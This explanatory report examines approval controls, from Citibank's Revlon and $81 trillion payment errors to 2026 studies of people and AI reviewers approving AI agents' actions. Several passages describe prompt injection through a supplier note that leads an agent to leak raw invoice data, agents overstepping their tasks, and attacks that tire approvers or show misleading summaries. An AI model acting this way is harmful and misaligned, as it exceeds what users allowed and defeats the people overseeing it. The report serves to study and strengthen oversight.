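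Existing standards and products do not yet satisfy all ten principles, as NIST acknowledges. *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, the project page of NIST's NCCoE, was still inviting comments in November. ("SI" stands for "super intelligence", the term federal agencies must now use for AI.) *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), the notice for a talk that month, still described the demonstration of agent identity as planned. The centre intends to publish a practice guide with example designs built and tested in its laboratories, but for now a firm has to assemble its own design from existing standards.

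## Citibank's mistaken Revlon payment

An approval step can fail even when it involves more people than dual authorisation requires. In August 2020 three people at Citibank checked and approved a payment on a loan to Revlon, the cosmetics company. The bank meant to send Revlon's lenders $7.8 million in interest, but it also sent them almost $894 million of its own money.

Judge Jesse Furman, who tried the resulting lawsuit in federal district court in Manhattan, reconstructed the afternoon of the payment almost minute by minute. The Second Circuit's appeal judgment, *Citibank, N.A. v. Brigade Capital Management, LP* (2022), repeats his findings nearly word for word.

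### What the software needed

Revlon had borrowed $1.8 billion in 2016 and did not have to repay it until September 2023. Citibank collected Revlon's payments and passed them on to the lenders. On 11 August 2020, five lenders were exchanging their shares of the loan for shares of a newer one, so Revlon had to pay them interest to date. For convenience, Revlon decided to pay the other lenders their interest too.

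Citibank processed loans in an application called Flexcube. The easiest way to make this payment, and perhaps the only one, was to enter the whole loan as repaid. Flexcube would then pay all the lenders their interest, and staff would direct the principal (the amount still owed) to a "wash account", an internal account for entries that move no cash out of the bank. Staff could then rebuild the loan without the five departing lenders.

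Flexcube sent every payment out by wire unless the user overrode that default. According to the bank's manual, staff who wanted to keep principal inside the bank had to tick three boxes (FRONT, FUND and PRINCIPAL) and enter the wash account's number beside each. All three people who handled the payment believed PRINCIPAL alone was enough.

Under the bank's "six-eye" approval procedure, a maker enters the payment, a checker verifies it and an approver makes a final check. For this payment, the maker and the checker worked for Wipro, an Indian contractor, and the approver was a senior Citibank manager in Delaware. The maker built the transaction between 5:15 and 5:45 p.m. and ticked only PRINCIPAL. *Citibank’s $900 Million Black Swan*, a commentary by the law firm Lowenstein Sandler, describes the resulting screen, which showed the principal going to an internal ledger account and an instruction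 to overwrite the default. The screen looked right to anyone who believed, as the maker did, that ticking PRINCIPAL was enough.

### A warning without an amount

The checker reviewed the entry and emailed the approver that the principal was "set to Wash". The approver replied, "Looks good, please proceed. Principal is going to wash."

When the checker went to release the payment, Flexcube displayed a warning that "Funds will be sent out of the bank" and asked whether he wanted to continue. The warning did not show the amount or whether the funds were interest, principal or both. The checker wanted the interest to leave the bank, so he clicked "YES". The same warning would presumably have appeared if the maker had ticked all three boxes, because the interest was going out by wire in any case, so it could not help the checker tell a correct entry from a wrong one.

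At 6:53 p.m. the maker sent the checker the supporting documents. The maker's screenshots listed $7.8 million in interest and $894 million in principal under "Amount Paid". He saw nothing wrong because he thought Flexcube had paid the principal into the wash account.

### The next morning

At about 9 a.m. on 12 August, the checker began his routine review of "cash breaks", which are discrepancies between the previous day's credits and debits. He found surprisingly large ones and realised that the lenders had received the principal. At 9:37 he emailed the approver.

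Both men still believed the entry was correct, so they suspected the software. The approver reported the problem to technical support at 10:26 and then warned his team that "Flexcube is not working properly". He learned only later that day that the two unticked boxes had caused the problem. Citibank started asking the lenders to return the money at about 2:25 p.m., nearly five hours after the checker's email.

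### The fight over the money

Some lenders returned about $385 million. Ten investment managers, acting for 126 lenders, refused to return roughly $500 million. The mistake had repaid these lenders in full, three years early, on a debt they might never have recovered, because Revlon was in serious financial trouble and its loan was trading at 20 to 30 cents on the dollar.

Citibank sued within a week. In February 2021 Furman ruled for the lenders under a New York rule that lets a creditor keep a mistaken payment of a debt if the creditor made no misrepresentation that caused the mistake and had no notice of it. The law firm Cadwalader points out that the amounts mattered to this ruling. Each lender had received what it was owed to the penny, and Furman thought that even a slightly different amount would have given the lenders reason to suspect an error.

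The appeals court overturned the ruling in September 2022. It held that the lenders had notice of the mistake and were not yet entitled to repayment. That December, all ten managers agreed to return the remaining $504 million and Furman dismissed the case, according to Bloomberg's *Citigroup’s $900 Million Revlon Blunder Ends With a Dismissal After Bank’s Victory*. Undoing the error took 28 months, although Citibank had found it in about 15 hours.

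### An $81 trillion credit

In April 2024 Citigroup, Citibank's parent, credited a client's account with $81 trillion instead of $280. The error became public in February 2025, when the Financial Times reported it. The Irish Times reprinted the report as *Citigroup erroneously credited client account with $81 trillion instead of $280* (2025).

The $280 consisted of four payments to a customer's account in Brazil. A check for possible sanctions violations had blocked them in March. The bank soon cleared them, but they remained stuck in its system, so the technology team told a payments employee to enter them by hand on a rarely used backup screen. The amount field on that screen already contained 15 zeros, which the user had to delete. The employee left them in, and a second official assigned to review the transaction also missed the error. A third employee noticed a problem with the bank's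 account balances and caught the entry 90 minutes after it posted. The bank reversed it several hours later.

No money left the bank. According to a Citigroup spokesperson quoted in *Citigroup’s $81 trillion mistake is a warning* (Lake, 2025), a payment of this size "could not actually have been executed" and the bank's preventive controls would have stopped any funds from leaving. That is easy to believe, since $81 trillion was about 540 times the bank's market value. The size of the figure also makes it odd that the backup screen accepted it, because even a very generous upper limit on that field would have rejected it.

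*Citi's $81 trillion mixup underscores the risks of manual processes* (Estrada, 2025) reports that the bank did not confirm the amount and said the mistake had nothing to do with its finance or accounting controls. An auditor might disagree, since the bank also described the mistake as an input error "between two Citi ledger accounts", and a ledger is a compliance-sensitive record.

The Irish Times also reports that Citigroup had ten near misses of at least $1 billion in 2024, down from 13 the year before. The Washington Times (2025) reports that in another case, an employee pasted an account number into the amount field, creating a credit of about $6 billion that the bank discovered the next business day. Banks do not have to report near misses, so nobody can reliably compare Citigroup's record with its rivals', although former regulators told the Financial Times that errors this large are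 unusual.

### Why three approvals failed

The Revlon payment had two independent approvals, because the checker and the approver were both authorised and neither had prepared the entry. The procedure was well suited to stopping a thief, who would have needed two accomplices, but an honest mistake could get through if all three people shared it.

That shared belief was the main cause. The manual contained the correct instruction, and anyone who had compared the entry with it would have seen two empty boxes. A fourth approver with the same training would probably have missed the error too.

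The belief was hard to correct because none of the screens clearly showed how much money was about to leave the bank. Revlon had sent Citibank $7.8 million for the interest that afternoon. Software that compared that amount with the $902 million going out could have held the payment, even if nobody involved understood the boxes.

It is harder to know how much the three relied on one another. The checker emailed the approver a conclusion, and the approver repeated it in his reply. However, the approver later wrote that the details on the screens had misled the team, which suggests he had not simply trusted the email. Since he held the same belief, he would probably have approved the payment even if he had examined every field himself.

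Experiments show that people check less when they can see a colleague's result. *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort* (Cymek, 2024) reports two experiments in which volunteers searched images for rare targets, a task modelled on reading mammograms. In each experiment, about 20 people worked alone and 40 worked in pairs, one after the other. When the second person could not see the first one's marks, neither reduced their effort. When the marks were visible, the second person searched for significantly less time than the first. The pairs still found more targets than people working alone, so a second check helped even when the second person did less work.

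Cymek also describes an earlier study of document checking in which the second reader spent less time and missed more errors if the first reader had been highly reliable. Bank approvers work in similar conditions, because most payments they see are correct. But an inspector who looks longer at an image is more likely to see the target, whereas the Citibank approver could have studied his screen for hours without noticing anything wrong. He needed different information to find the error, such as the manual or a list of the wires about to go out.

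### The arithmetic of shared mistakes

If three checkers each miss 10% of errors and their mistakes are independent, the chance that all three miss a given error is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001, or one in a thousand.

If half of each checker's misses come from a misunderstanding that all three share, all three miss the same 5% of errors. Each checker also misses about 5.3% of the remaining errors, independently of the others, which keeps its overall miss rate at 10%. The chance that all three miss an error is then 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.053³, or about 5%. That is 50 times the earlier figure, although each checker is as good as before. Adding the second and third checkers only halves the number of errors that get through.

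A bank that tested its staff one at a time would not notice the difference, because each person would score 90% in both cases. To detect it, the bank would have to plant errors in test payments and see which errors passed the whole chain.

Safety engineers have studied this problem for decades, particularly in nuclear plants. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission explains that existing models estimate how strongly two successive human errors depend on each other from what the two situations have in common. Its newer model also accounts for how the first failure changes the context for later actions. At Citibank, the approver made his decision in the context of the maker's entry and the checker's email.

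An older method called THERP has five levels of dependence. Its formula, as given in *Human reliability assessment of intelligent coal mine hoist system*, puts the chance that one error follows another at (1 + αp) / (1 + α). Here p is the usual error rate, and α is a number that falls as dependence rises. With p at 10%, and the same level of dependence between each checker and the next, the results are:

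| Dependence | α | Next checker also misses the error | All three miss it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | Infinite | 10% | 0.1% |
| Low | 19 | 14.5% | 0.2% |
| Moderate | 6 | 22.9% | 0.5% |
| High | 1 | 55% | 3% |
| Complete | 0 | 100% | 10% |

The table illustrates the effect but cannot predict a bank's losses, because THERP's developers documented no technical basis for these dependence levels. Even low dependence doubles the number of errors that all three checkers miss. Dependence was close to complete for the Revlon error, because anyone who shared the maker's belief was almost certain to approve his entry.

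### Approval compared with reconciliation

In both cases a detective control found what the approvals had missed:

| | Revlon payment, 2020 | $280 credit, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| People who passed it | Three | Two |
| What revealed the error | A comparison of the previous day's credits and debits | The bank's account balances |
| Time until someone noticed | About 15 hours | 90 minutes after posting |
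| Where the money was by then | With 315 lenders | Still in the bank's own ledger |
| Result | About $500 million in dispute until December 2022 | Reversed within hours |

In the Revlon case, the checker who had approved the payment the evening before found the error in the morning. He was no more careful than before and still thought that the maker had ticked the right box, but he now had figures showing where the money had gone, and those did not depend on what he believed about Flexcube.

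This is a good argument for reconciliation, although it still misses most forged supplier accounts and often comes too late to recover the money.

A bank can avoid the delay by making the same comparison before it releases the money. The software would list the pending wires, and someone would compare their total with the amount the bank expected to pay. In the Revlon case, the bank may even have had time to wait until morning, since the team's instructions that afternoon gave the closing date as either 11 or 12 August. The 2024 entry was due for processing at the start of the next business day, so the bank had all night to run an automatic check.

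Holding overnight only the payments whose outgoing total exceeds the money received to fund them would have caught the Revlon error. It would also affect far fewer payments than holding every one, which would be expensive and would make some of them late.

### If an agent had prepared the payment

Neither case involved AI. An AI agent might well have avoided the maker's mistake, because it can read the manual before each payment, however rare the transaction. But it could easily have ticked only one box too if it had learned the procedure from earlier transactions that staff had set up wrongly, or if its instructions said only "set principal to wash".

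If an agent prepared the entry, the approvers would still believe, wrongly, that ticking one box was enough. They might even reject an entry with all three boxes ticked. If the agent ticked only one, they would approve it for the same reason as in 2020, and a fluent message from the agent saying that the principal was going to the wash account would give them no new information. Experiments have begun to measure how well people check an agent's proposals, but closer attention would not have corrected this belief.

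Replacing the people with more agents could make matters worse. An agent and a human checker probably make somewhat different mistakes, which is an advantage of using both. Three agents running on the same model would lose that advantage, because their mistakes could be almost perfectly correlated.

The warning would not work any better on an agent. The agent would know that the interest had to leave the bank, so it would have the same reason as the checker to continue. It is less clear how an agent would handle the backup screen from 2024. It would probably notice 15 stray zeros, and an agent connected directly to the payment system would never see them. An agent could still make other errors of scale, such as entering 280 in a field that counts in cents, which would pay the customer $2.80.

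The most useful safeguard is the same whether a person or an agent prepares the payment. The payment system should calculate the total that will leave the account, compare it with an expected amount from a source the preparer does not control, and hold the payment if the two differ. The audit trail should include both figures and the name of anyone who released a held payment.

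## Experiments on people approving an agent's actions

Three people at Citibank missed the same error, but one case cannot show how often approvers catch errors. Researchers measure this by planting errors in an AI agent's work and counting how many people stop it. Most of the experiments date from 2026 and involve coding or everyday office tasks.

### Permitted steps, forbidden result

An approval request usually shows only the agent's next action. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of what this can hide. A user asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send the outside auditor "summary totals only". One supplier's note contains planted instructions, and the agent follows them by copying raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv. It then asks for permission to send report.csv to the auditor. The agent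 may send files, the auditor is an approved recipient and the file name is ordinary, so someone who sees only this request has no reason to refuse it. Sending the file still breaks the user's instruction, because its contents were copied from the raw invoices.

Hossain and colleagues call this a cumulative authorisation failure. Splitting a large payment to stay under an approval limit has a similar effect. Their remedy is an approval screen called the Cumulative Consent Ledger, which follows four principles:

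| Principle | What the approver sees in the invoice case |
|---|---|
| Restate the intent | The user's original words, "summary totals only" |
| Bind the review to the exact action | The tool, file and recipient, which come from the system's own record and not from the agent's description. The system checks again if any of them changes after the review |
| Show the combined consequence | One statement: the attachment came from raw invoice rows, and sending it would transfer it to the auditor |
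| Keep claims checkable | Links to the logged events behind the statement, and a notice wherever evidence is missing |

The screen does not label the action a violation, so the approver still has to compare the consequence with the user's words.

To test the design, the researchers recruited 80 unpaid volunteers through social media and assigned 20 to each of four screens. Each volunteer decided on 12 requests, half of which were forbidden. The plainest screen gave a short description of the action, and the next added exact details such as the file and recipient. The last two showed the same facts, including the user's restriction and the full history, but one listed the history in time order and the other used the new design.

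| Screen | Forbidden requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 66 of 120 (55.0%) | 110 of 120 (91.7%) | 16.3 seconds |
| Exact details added | 52 of 120 (43.3%) | 108 of 120 (90.0%) | 23.4 seconds |
| Restriction and full log added | 39 of 120 (32.5%) | 105 of 120 (87.5%) | 38.6 seconds |
| Cumulative Consent Ledger | 29 of 120 (24.2%) | 103 of 120 (85.8%) | 33.2 seconds |

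Most of the improvement came from giving people more evidence, and the benefit of organising it is much less certain. After adjusting for differences such as task type and workflow length, the researchers estimated that the new design cut forbidden approvals by 7.9 percentage points compared with the log, with a 95% interval from 19.7 points fewer to 3.8 points more. When a violation depended on a chain of several steps, volunteers approved 7 of 30 forbidden requests with each screen.

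The even split between forbidden and legitimate requests also makes the results hard to apply to real workplaces. Suppose one request in 1,000 is forbidden in a real accounts department. If staff refused each kind of request at the same rate as the volunteers using the new design, they would turn down about 187 legitimate requests for each forbidden one they stopped. Few firms would tolerate that, so staff would learn to refuse far fewer requests and would probably stop fewer forbidden ones too.

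### How often people catch errors

Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 Americans who did not work in software supervise an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, such as handling email and booking an airport ride. Seven of the actions went beyond the task, including reading private messages and permanently deleting an old timesheet.

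The 34 people who had to decide on every action approved 40.3% of the seven overreaching actions. Another 44 people decided only on the ten actions that an AI filter had escalated to them, which included all seven, and approved 46.1%. The remaining 35 first wrote standing rules for four kinds of action, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, then approved 66.8% of the overreaching actions that came back to them. Overall, the share of overreaching actions this group blocked was 20.1 percentage points lower than in the group that decided on every action, with a 95% interval of 8.1 to 32.1 points. Yan does not establish why, but writing a rule may have made people feel they had already dealt with the risk.

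Some approvals in Yan's experiment were not mistakes. Of the 34 people who approved every action, 30 accepted an unrequested call to the airport to confirm a flight, which many travellers would welcome. Only seven let the agent post publicly that they were travelling. A firm has less room for such leniency, because even a helpful change to a supplier's record is unauthorised if nobody with authority asked for it.

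Errors in finished work are harder to spot than actions outside the task. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people with at least basic Python skills six programming tasks to complete with a coding agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code passed all the automatic checks but contained a defect. The researchers had warned participants that these checks covered only basic functions. Participants fixed 28 of the 71 hidden defects with usable results (39%). In 34 of the 43 cases where they missed the defect, they rated their confidence at four or five out of five. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they found the defect and 5.8 minutes on the others.

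Participants fixed between 8% and 75% of the defects, depending on the task. The highest share was on a billing task, in which the agent had to total a member's charges and treat approved, refunded and cancelled amounts differently. This task was the closest to bookkeeping, but one task is not enough to show that people check accounts better than other work.

The largest experiment also had the lowest catch rate. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, used to ask its user by default before running most commands. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a study of 1,053 paid testers who thought they were in an ordinary coding study. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Approving it had no effect, because only the text had changed. Just 143 testers (13.6%) refused.

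| Experiment | Share of requests or tasks with a planted problem | Share of these problems that people caught |
|---|---|---|
| Hossain and colleagues, four screens | 50% | 45% to 76% |
| Yan, people who approved every action | 39% | 60% |
| Dissanayake and colleagues, hidden defects | 33%, plus another 33% with obvious defects | 39% |
| Anthropic | One request per session | 13.6% |

The tasks and participants differ too much to attribute this ranking to rarity alone. But the ranking fits a long-standing result from research on visual search, including baggage screening, that people miss more targets when targets are rare. Errors in a well-run accounts department are much rarer than in any of the first three experiments. If the bank's reviewer in the earlier cost example caught 13.6% of errors instead of half, the error rate above which a $2.50 review of an $800 payment pays for itself would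 rise from one payment in 160 to about one in 44.

### Volume, habit and experience

Claude Code users approve 97% of requests to run a command, according to Anthropic. They reject 39% of the plans the agent presents before starting work. Some of those rejections must come from users who changed their minds, but the gap suggests that people read a plan more carefully than a command request that follows dozens of others.

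Most requests are harmless, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that a reviewer was careless. An AI reviewer at OpenAI approves 99.1% of the requests it receives, a higher share than Claude Code's human users approve. An auditor who finds that a manager approved 97% of an agent's entries therefore needs to know how many of those entries were wrong.

The fall in catch rates during sessions is better evidence of approval fatigue. Anthropic's testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more earlier requests. Unless the researchers randomised the timing of the test, part of this drop could have occurred because the testers who reached 50 requests were the ones who clicked fastest.

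Fatigue can make asking for approval of every action less safe than asking less often. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) reaches this conclusion by modeling a reviewer whose attention declines with each request, not by experimenting on people. Yan's results show that reducing the number of requests is not enough. People who wrote rules received an average of 10.9 requests instead of 18, but they approved more of the overreaching actions. Fatigue cannot explain much of this, because the whole session lasted about 11 minutes.

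Users also reduce the number of approval requests by writing rules that let some commands run without approval. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written at least one such rule, and many of these rules were broad enough to permit almost anything. Similarly, an accounting supervisor might set all of one supplier's invoices to approve automatically. An auditor who looked only at individual approvals would miss that decision.

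Users tend to supervise agents less closely as they gain experience. The Decoder reports on an Anthropic usage study in which new users let the agent work without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, and that share rose with experience. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) reports interviews and a survey in which software practitioners said that how closely they watched an agent depended on the risk of the task and their trust in the agent, but also on time and fatigue.

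Skill in the underlying work seems to matter more than experience with AI agents. In the study by Dissanayake and colleagues, beginners in Python fixed 16.7% of the hidden defects, intermediate programmers 39.1% and advanced programmers 57.1%. The beginner and advanced groups had only six and seven members, respectively. People who often delegated work to AI agents did no better than those who rarely did. A firm choosing an approver for an agent's journal entries should therefore look for someone who knows accounting, even if they have never used the agent.

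Visible failures appear to restore attention only briefly. Participants who had just dealt with an obvious failure fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects in the next task. When one correct task came in between, they fixed 1 of 11. These numbers are small. The tasks also differed in difficulty, but the gap remained after adjustment for that.

### Whether explanations help

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies with 12 people each, all or nearly all employees of a large technology firm. The agent completed tasks in a web browser and showed a log of its steps. In the initial study, participants and the agent together reached a wrong result in 16 of 31 attempts. Ten of those errors came from one task, working out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to an aquarium.

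The researchers then designed a new screen that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions and linked each one to the evidence. In the final study, 12 new participants judged eight finished answers each, half of them wrong. The new screen raised the share of correct judgements from 72.9% to 77.1%, an increase of two judgements out of 48. The reported averages imply that participants accepted 11 of the 24 wrong answers with each screen.

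Participants who recognised a wrong answer took about 230 seconds on average with the new screen, compared with 271 seconds with the ordinary log. The new screen also made participants more confident when they accepted a wrong answer, raising their average confidence from 3.6 to 4.8 on a seven-point scale. This is a large effect by the usual conventions (0.85 standard deviations), but the 95% interval runs from 0.01 to 1.88. Participants who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the agent had followed a reasonable process.

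In the experiment by Hossain and colleagues, by contrast, people's confidence matched their accuracy slightly better with the new design than with the log. The source of the information may explain the difference. Hossain's screen took its facts from a recorder that did not use the agent's account of its work. The screen in Grunde-McLaughlin's study was based on the agent's reasoning, so it showed a green tick if the agent wrongly believed it had met a requirement.

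This is another reason to build approval screens from data in the system that holds the record, though a confident but wrong summary could still mislead people. Hossain and colleagues want someone to test this by showing people deliberately false or incomplete summaries.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* describes work at Google DeepMind that anticipates attacks designed to tire approvers or show them harmless-looking summaries. *Are You Sure?* (2026), an experiment with 303 participants, found that people were widely susceptible to deception by an agent. It recommends warnings that interrupt the user and checks that take little effort. Calling the supplier's known number takes fairly little effort, and a forged letter cannot influence the answer.

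### AI models as approvers

If people catch so few errors, a firm might ask a second AI model to approve the agent's actions. Anthropic and OpenAI both do this in their coding agents. In Anthropic's experiment, the reviewer blocked 937 of 1,053 dangerous commands, or 89%. In *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026), OpenAI's reviewer refused the action in 90.3% of invented cases where an agent went too far, and in 99.3% of those where hidden text had redirected it. Sessions stopped for human approval about 200 times less often than before.

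Both companies designed these tests for their own products, and the dangerous cases were fairly clear. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested an earlier version of Anthropic's system on 128 requests that left the extent of the user's permission unclear. The agent took 253 actions that changed something, and the system missed 81.0% of the unsafe ones. It did not examine edits to files inside the project, which made up more than a third of all the actions. This is the same kind of gap as the unlogged database access at Indian companies. Among the actions it did examine, the system missed 70.3% of the unsafe ones and blocked 31.9% of the safe ones.

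Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that the reviewer model missed 17% of 52 real actions in which an agent had overstepped. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the model identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had approved the action. For instance, a user asked the agent to clean up some proposed code changes, and the reviewer took that as permission to overwrite shared history. An accounting agent's reviewer could likewise take "sort out this supplier's invoices" as permission to add a new bank account.

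Ordinary mistakes are harder for AI reviewers to catch than dangerous commands. *Catching One in Five* (2026) examined an agent that took food orders for brands in South-East Asia and an AI judge that checked its conversations. In one batch, the judge caught two of the nine recurring problems that human reviewers found. In another batch of 100 conversations, it flagged nothing, while human reviewers confirmed 23 defects. A wrong but believable accrual is more like these defects than like a command to delete a database.

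An AI reviewer can also miss the same dangerous commands that people miss. Anthropic's figures show that 116 dangerous commands got past its reviewer, and the human testers refused only six of them (5%). They refused 137 of the 937 dangerous commands that the reviewer blocked (15%), so the commands that the model missed were harder for people too. Requiring approval from both would have raised the catch rate only from 89.0% to 89.6%. A person who saw just a few requests a day might raise it more.

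Whether a second model misses the same errors as the first depends partly on which company made it. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts that a Claude model had written. Two reviews by that model, each in a new session, found 42.7% of the errors. One review by the Claude model and one by OpenAI's GPT-5.4 found 56.7%. The Claude and GPT-5.4 reviews both found 41.2% of the errors that either one found, compared with 52.2% for the two Claude reviews.

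The pair still missed 43% of the errors. Two reviews by GPT-5.4 alone were not significantly worse than the mixed pair, so some of the gain may have come from using a stronger reviewer rather than a different one. Song also cites a 2025 analysis by Kim and colleagues of more than 350 models. On one set of tests, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, and the errors of larger, more accurate models were more alike.

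Changing what a reviewer sees may help more than changing its model. Anthropic shows its reviewer only the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions. It leaves out the agent's explanations, which could persuade the reviewer to make a bad decision, and the documents the agent read, which may contain hidden instructions. Including both made the reviewer worse at catching overreach.

Software that tracks where data came from can work without a model. Hossain and colleagues also used the recorder behind their screen as an automatic gate, which blocked any action that appeared to break the user's restriction or lacked enough evidence. In tests with two small language models, the gate cut attack runs that ended in a forbidden effect from 110 of 240 to 13. The agents completed 206 of 240 legitimate tasks with the gate and 214 without it. The gate needs a complete record of the agent's actions,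 and only 76.7% of legitimate tasks finished when the researchers removed part of it.

Another proposal is to predict the approver's choice. *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (2025) describes a model that predicted which permissions a user would grant, and its high-confidence predictions were 94.4% accurate. Such a model can save clicks, but it copies the user's habits, including any habit of granting too much, so it would not give a firm an independent approval.

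### Whether a regulator accepts a model's approval

Where rules require a second person, as they do for US drug makers' master production records and for biometric matches in the EU, a model cannot fill that role. FINRA says its rules are technologically neutral and apply when a firm uses generative AI, so a registered principal must still review a broker's transactions.

Regulators are more open to AI as an additional control, such as the AI monitors in the Financial Stability Board's draft. The Jersey Financial Services Commission's *Guidance on the use of AI in Jersey's financial services sector* advises firms to apply stronger controls where AI acts without real-time human approval, and to have enough skilled people to oversee decisions that matter for compliance.

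If no rule requires a person to approve them, a firm may let a model release low-risk actions. It should log each decision under the model's name and version. One advantage of using a model as a control is that the firm can test it on thousands of planted errors overnight and show the auditor its miss rate, which is much harder to do with a supervisor.

Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. This advice is consistent with its experiment, because the testers faced a stream of routine requests. A supervisor who reviews three changes of bank details a week is more likely to notice a bad one than someone approving a steady stream of requests.

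### What carries over to accountants and quality staff

The percentages from these experiments do not apply directly to accountants and quality staff. These reviewers know their subject, and the Python results suggest that this helps. They also sign under their own names and can lose their jobs, while the paid testers were working on an invented project. Even when the stakes are high, though, approvers can miss errors, as Citibank's did.

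Other differences make errors easier to catch in the experiments than in practice. Hossain's sessions lasted about 20 minutes and Yan's about 11, but a supervisor approves similar entries for years, nearly all of them correct. As agents improve, their errors will become rarer and less obvious, which may lower catch rates further.

The experiments also provide little evidence about segregation of duties. In most of them, one person both supervised the agent and approved its actions, so the results concern confirmation. No experiment compared this with independent approval by a colleague, who may be less attached to the request but also knows less about what the requester meant.

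Some results recur across different tasks, so they seem likely to hold outside the laboratory. Approvers do better when they can see the evidence behind a request, and their confidence is a poor sign that they are right. Logs are also a poor way to tell whether someone reviewed the work. Dissanayake and colleagues recorded eye movements, heart rates, keystrokes and cursor movements, but neither eye movements nor heart rates reliably distinguished people who found a defect from those who missed it. Those who found it spent more time without typing, perhaps because they were reading, and a log of clicks would show that time as inactivity.

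### The missing study

Nobody appears to have tested accountants or quality staff approving an agent's changes in their own software, over weeks, with errors as rare as they are in practice. Such a study could randomly assign 120 accountants to four groups of 30. In the first group, the person who requested an action would confirm it. In the second, a colleague would approve it. The third would use an AI reviewer that passes doubtful cases to a person, and the fourth would rely on reconciliation afterwards.

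If each accountant received 100 requests a day for eight weeks, and one in 200 contained a planted error, each group would receive 600 planted errors, five times as many as on each of Hossain's screens. At a catch rate of 30%, the 95% confidence interval would extend about four percentage points either side, or somewhat more because one person's decisions resemble each other. The ledger would have to keep planted errors from taking effect, much as Anthropic changed only the text its testers saw. The researchers should also count the legitimate requests each group delayed and record whether approvers consulted a source outside the software.

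Firms can run smaller experiments of this kind themselves. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) suggests planting test errors in ordinary work and giving approvers who miss them a break, different duties or more training. The results would also give auditors a measured catch rate for the approvers, which a log of approvals cannot provide.

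## Approval steps and action logs in current business software

Most firms get their approval steps with their accounting or customer software rather than designing their own, so a vendor's default settings often determine which of an agent's actions anyone reviews. Vendors clearly write their documentation with auditors in mind, and it frequently mentions audit trails, minimal permissions and human oversight. But the controls that are on by default vary a great deal, even among one vendor's products.

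### What Microsoft's agents may do unasked

The Payables Agent is part of Dynamics 365 Business Central, Microsoft's accounting package for smaller firms. According to Microsoft's *FAQ for Payables Agent*, it monitors a mailbox for supplier invoices, extracts the amounts, looks for the supplier in the firm's list, suggests an account for each line and saves a draft invoice, all without needing approval. A person must approve before the agent creates a new supplier or turns a draft into a purchase invoice. The agent never posts an invoice.

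Requiring a person to approve new suppliers is a useful check against fraudsters who invent them. An invoice forged in the name of an existing supplier is harder to stop. The agent can match suppliers by similar names and addresses, so it could turn the forged invoice into an ordinary-looking draft, and the reviewer would have to notice that nobody had ordered the goods.

Microsoft's tools for building agents leave much more to the customer. In the Dynamics 365 finance and operations applications, which larger firms use, agents can connect through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for linking agents to other software. Microsoft says a connected agent can create, read, update and delete the application's data. ERP Today's *Microsoft Gives AI Agents a Governed Path into Dynamics 365 ERP* reports that platform update 10.0.47 turns these data tools on by default. The limits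 come from access rights, since Microsoft says the system rejects any call that the user's role does not allow, so an agent can probably edit suppliers if the user's role allows it.

Copilot Studio, Microsoft's product for building custom agents, has similarly open defaults. According to Microsoft's *Add Copilot Studio workflows as tools to agents*, an agent can by default use a workflow at any time once someone has added it as a tool, and the option to ask the end user first is off. A developer who accepts both defaults could give an agent a payment workflow that it can run without asking anyone.

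Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant in Microsoft's office software, takes the opposite approach. Microsoft says that once the user has allowed a connection to an outside program, Copilot can retrieve data without asking, but it asks before other operations and shows the data it would send. Developers can turn off this confirmation for a tool by marking it as read-only, so a payment tool mislabelled as read-only would run without asking the user.

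Microsoft has also announced a firmer control for Copilot Studio that does not depend on the agent's instructions. In a roadmap entry of 1 September, Microsoft (2026) described a switch for individual tools that pauses the agent until a person approves the call, approves the tool for the rest of the session or denies the call. The feature was still in development then, with general release planned for the same month. The session option deserves caution in an accounts department, because a clerk who chose it for one payment would presumably let the agent send later payments in that session without asking.

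### Whether the requester may approve

In Copilot Studio, the new request appears in the chat where the agent is working, so the person who answers it will usually be the person who asked for the action. Auditors call this a confirmation.

A firm can set up independent approval with an agent flow, an automated sequence of steps that waits for named approvers. Microsoft's *Advanced approvals in agent flows (preview)* describes flows with several stages, where no one can approve more than one stage. Microsoft lists this rule as a known limitation, but an auditor would count it as a safeguard. The rule does not stop the requester from approving a stage, so the firm itself has to exclude the requester.

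The preview also let conditions between stages approve a request automatically, for example when the amount was small. Approval requests could not carry file attachments, so a supervisor asked to approve new bank details would have had to open the supplier's letter somewhere else, and a busy supervisor might not have done so. Microsoft has since described approval stages that an AI model decides. A firm can combine these with human stages, so a record showing two approvals may include only one by a person.

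Creatio, which sells software for managing customers and workflows, offers both kinds of approval. An administrator writes a policy for a tool and selects either "self-confirmation", in which the user chatting with the agent approves, or "delegated approval", in which the request goes to a designated approver. If the user does not respond to a self-confirmation within the time limit, which is five minutes by default, Creatio sends the request to delegated approval. This is safer than treating no response as approval, but if a clerk hesitates over an odd account number, the decision passes to a colleague who does not know about her doubts.

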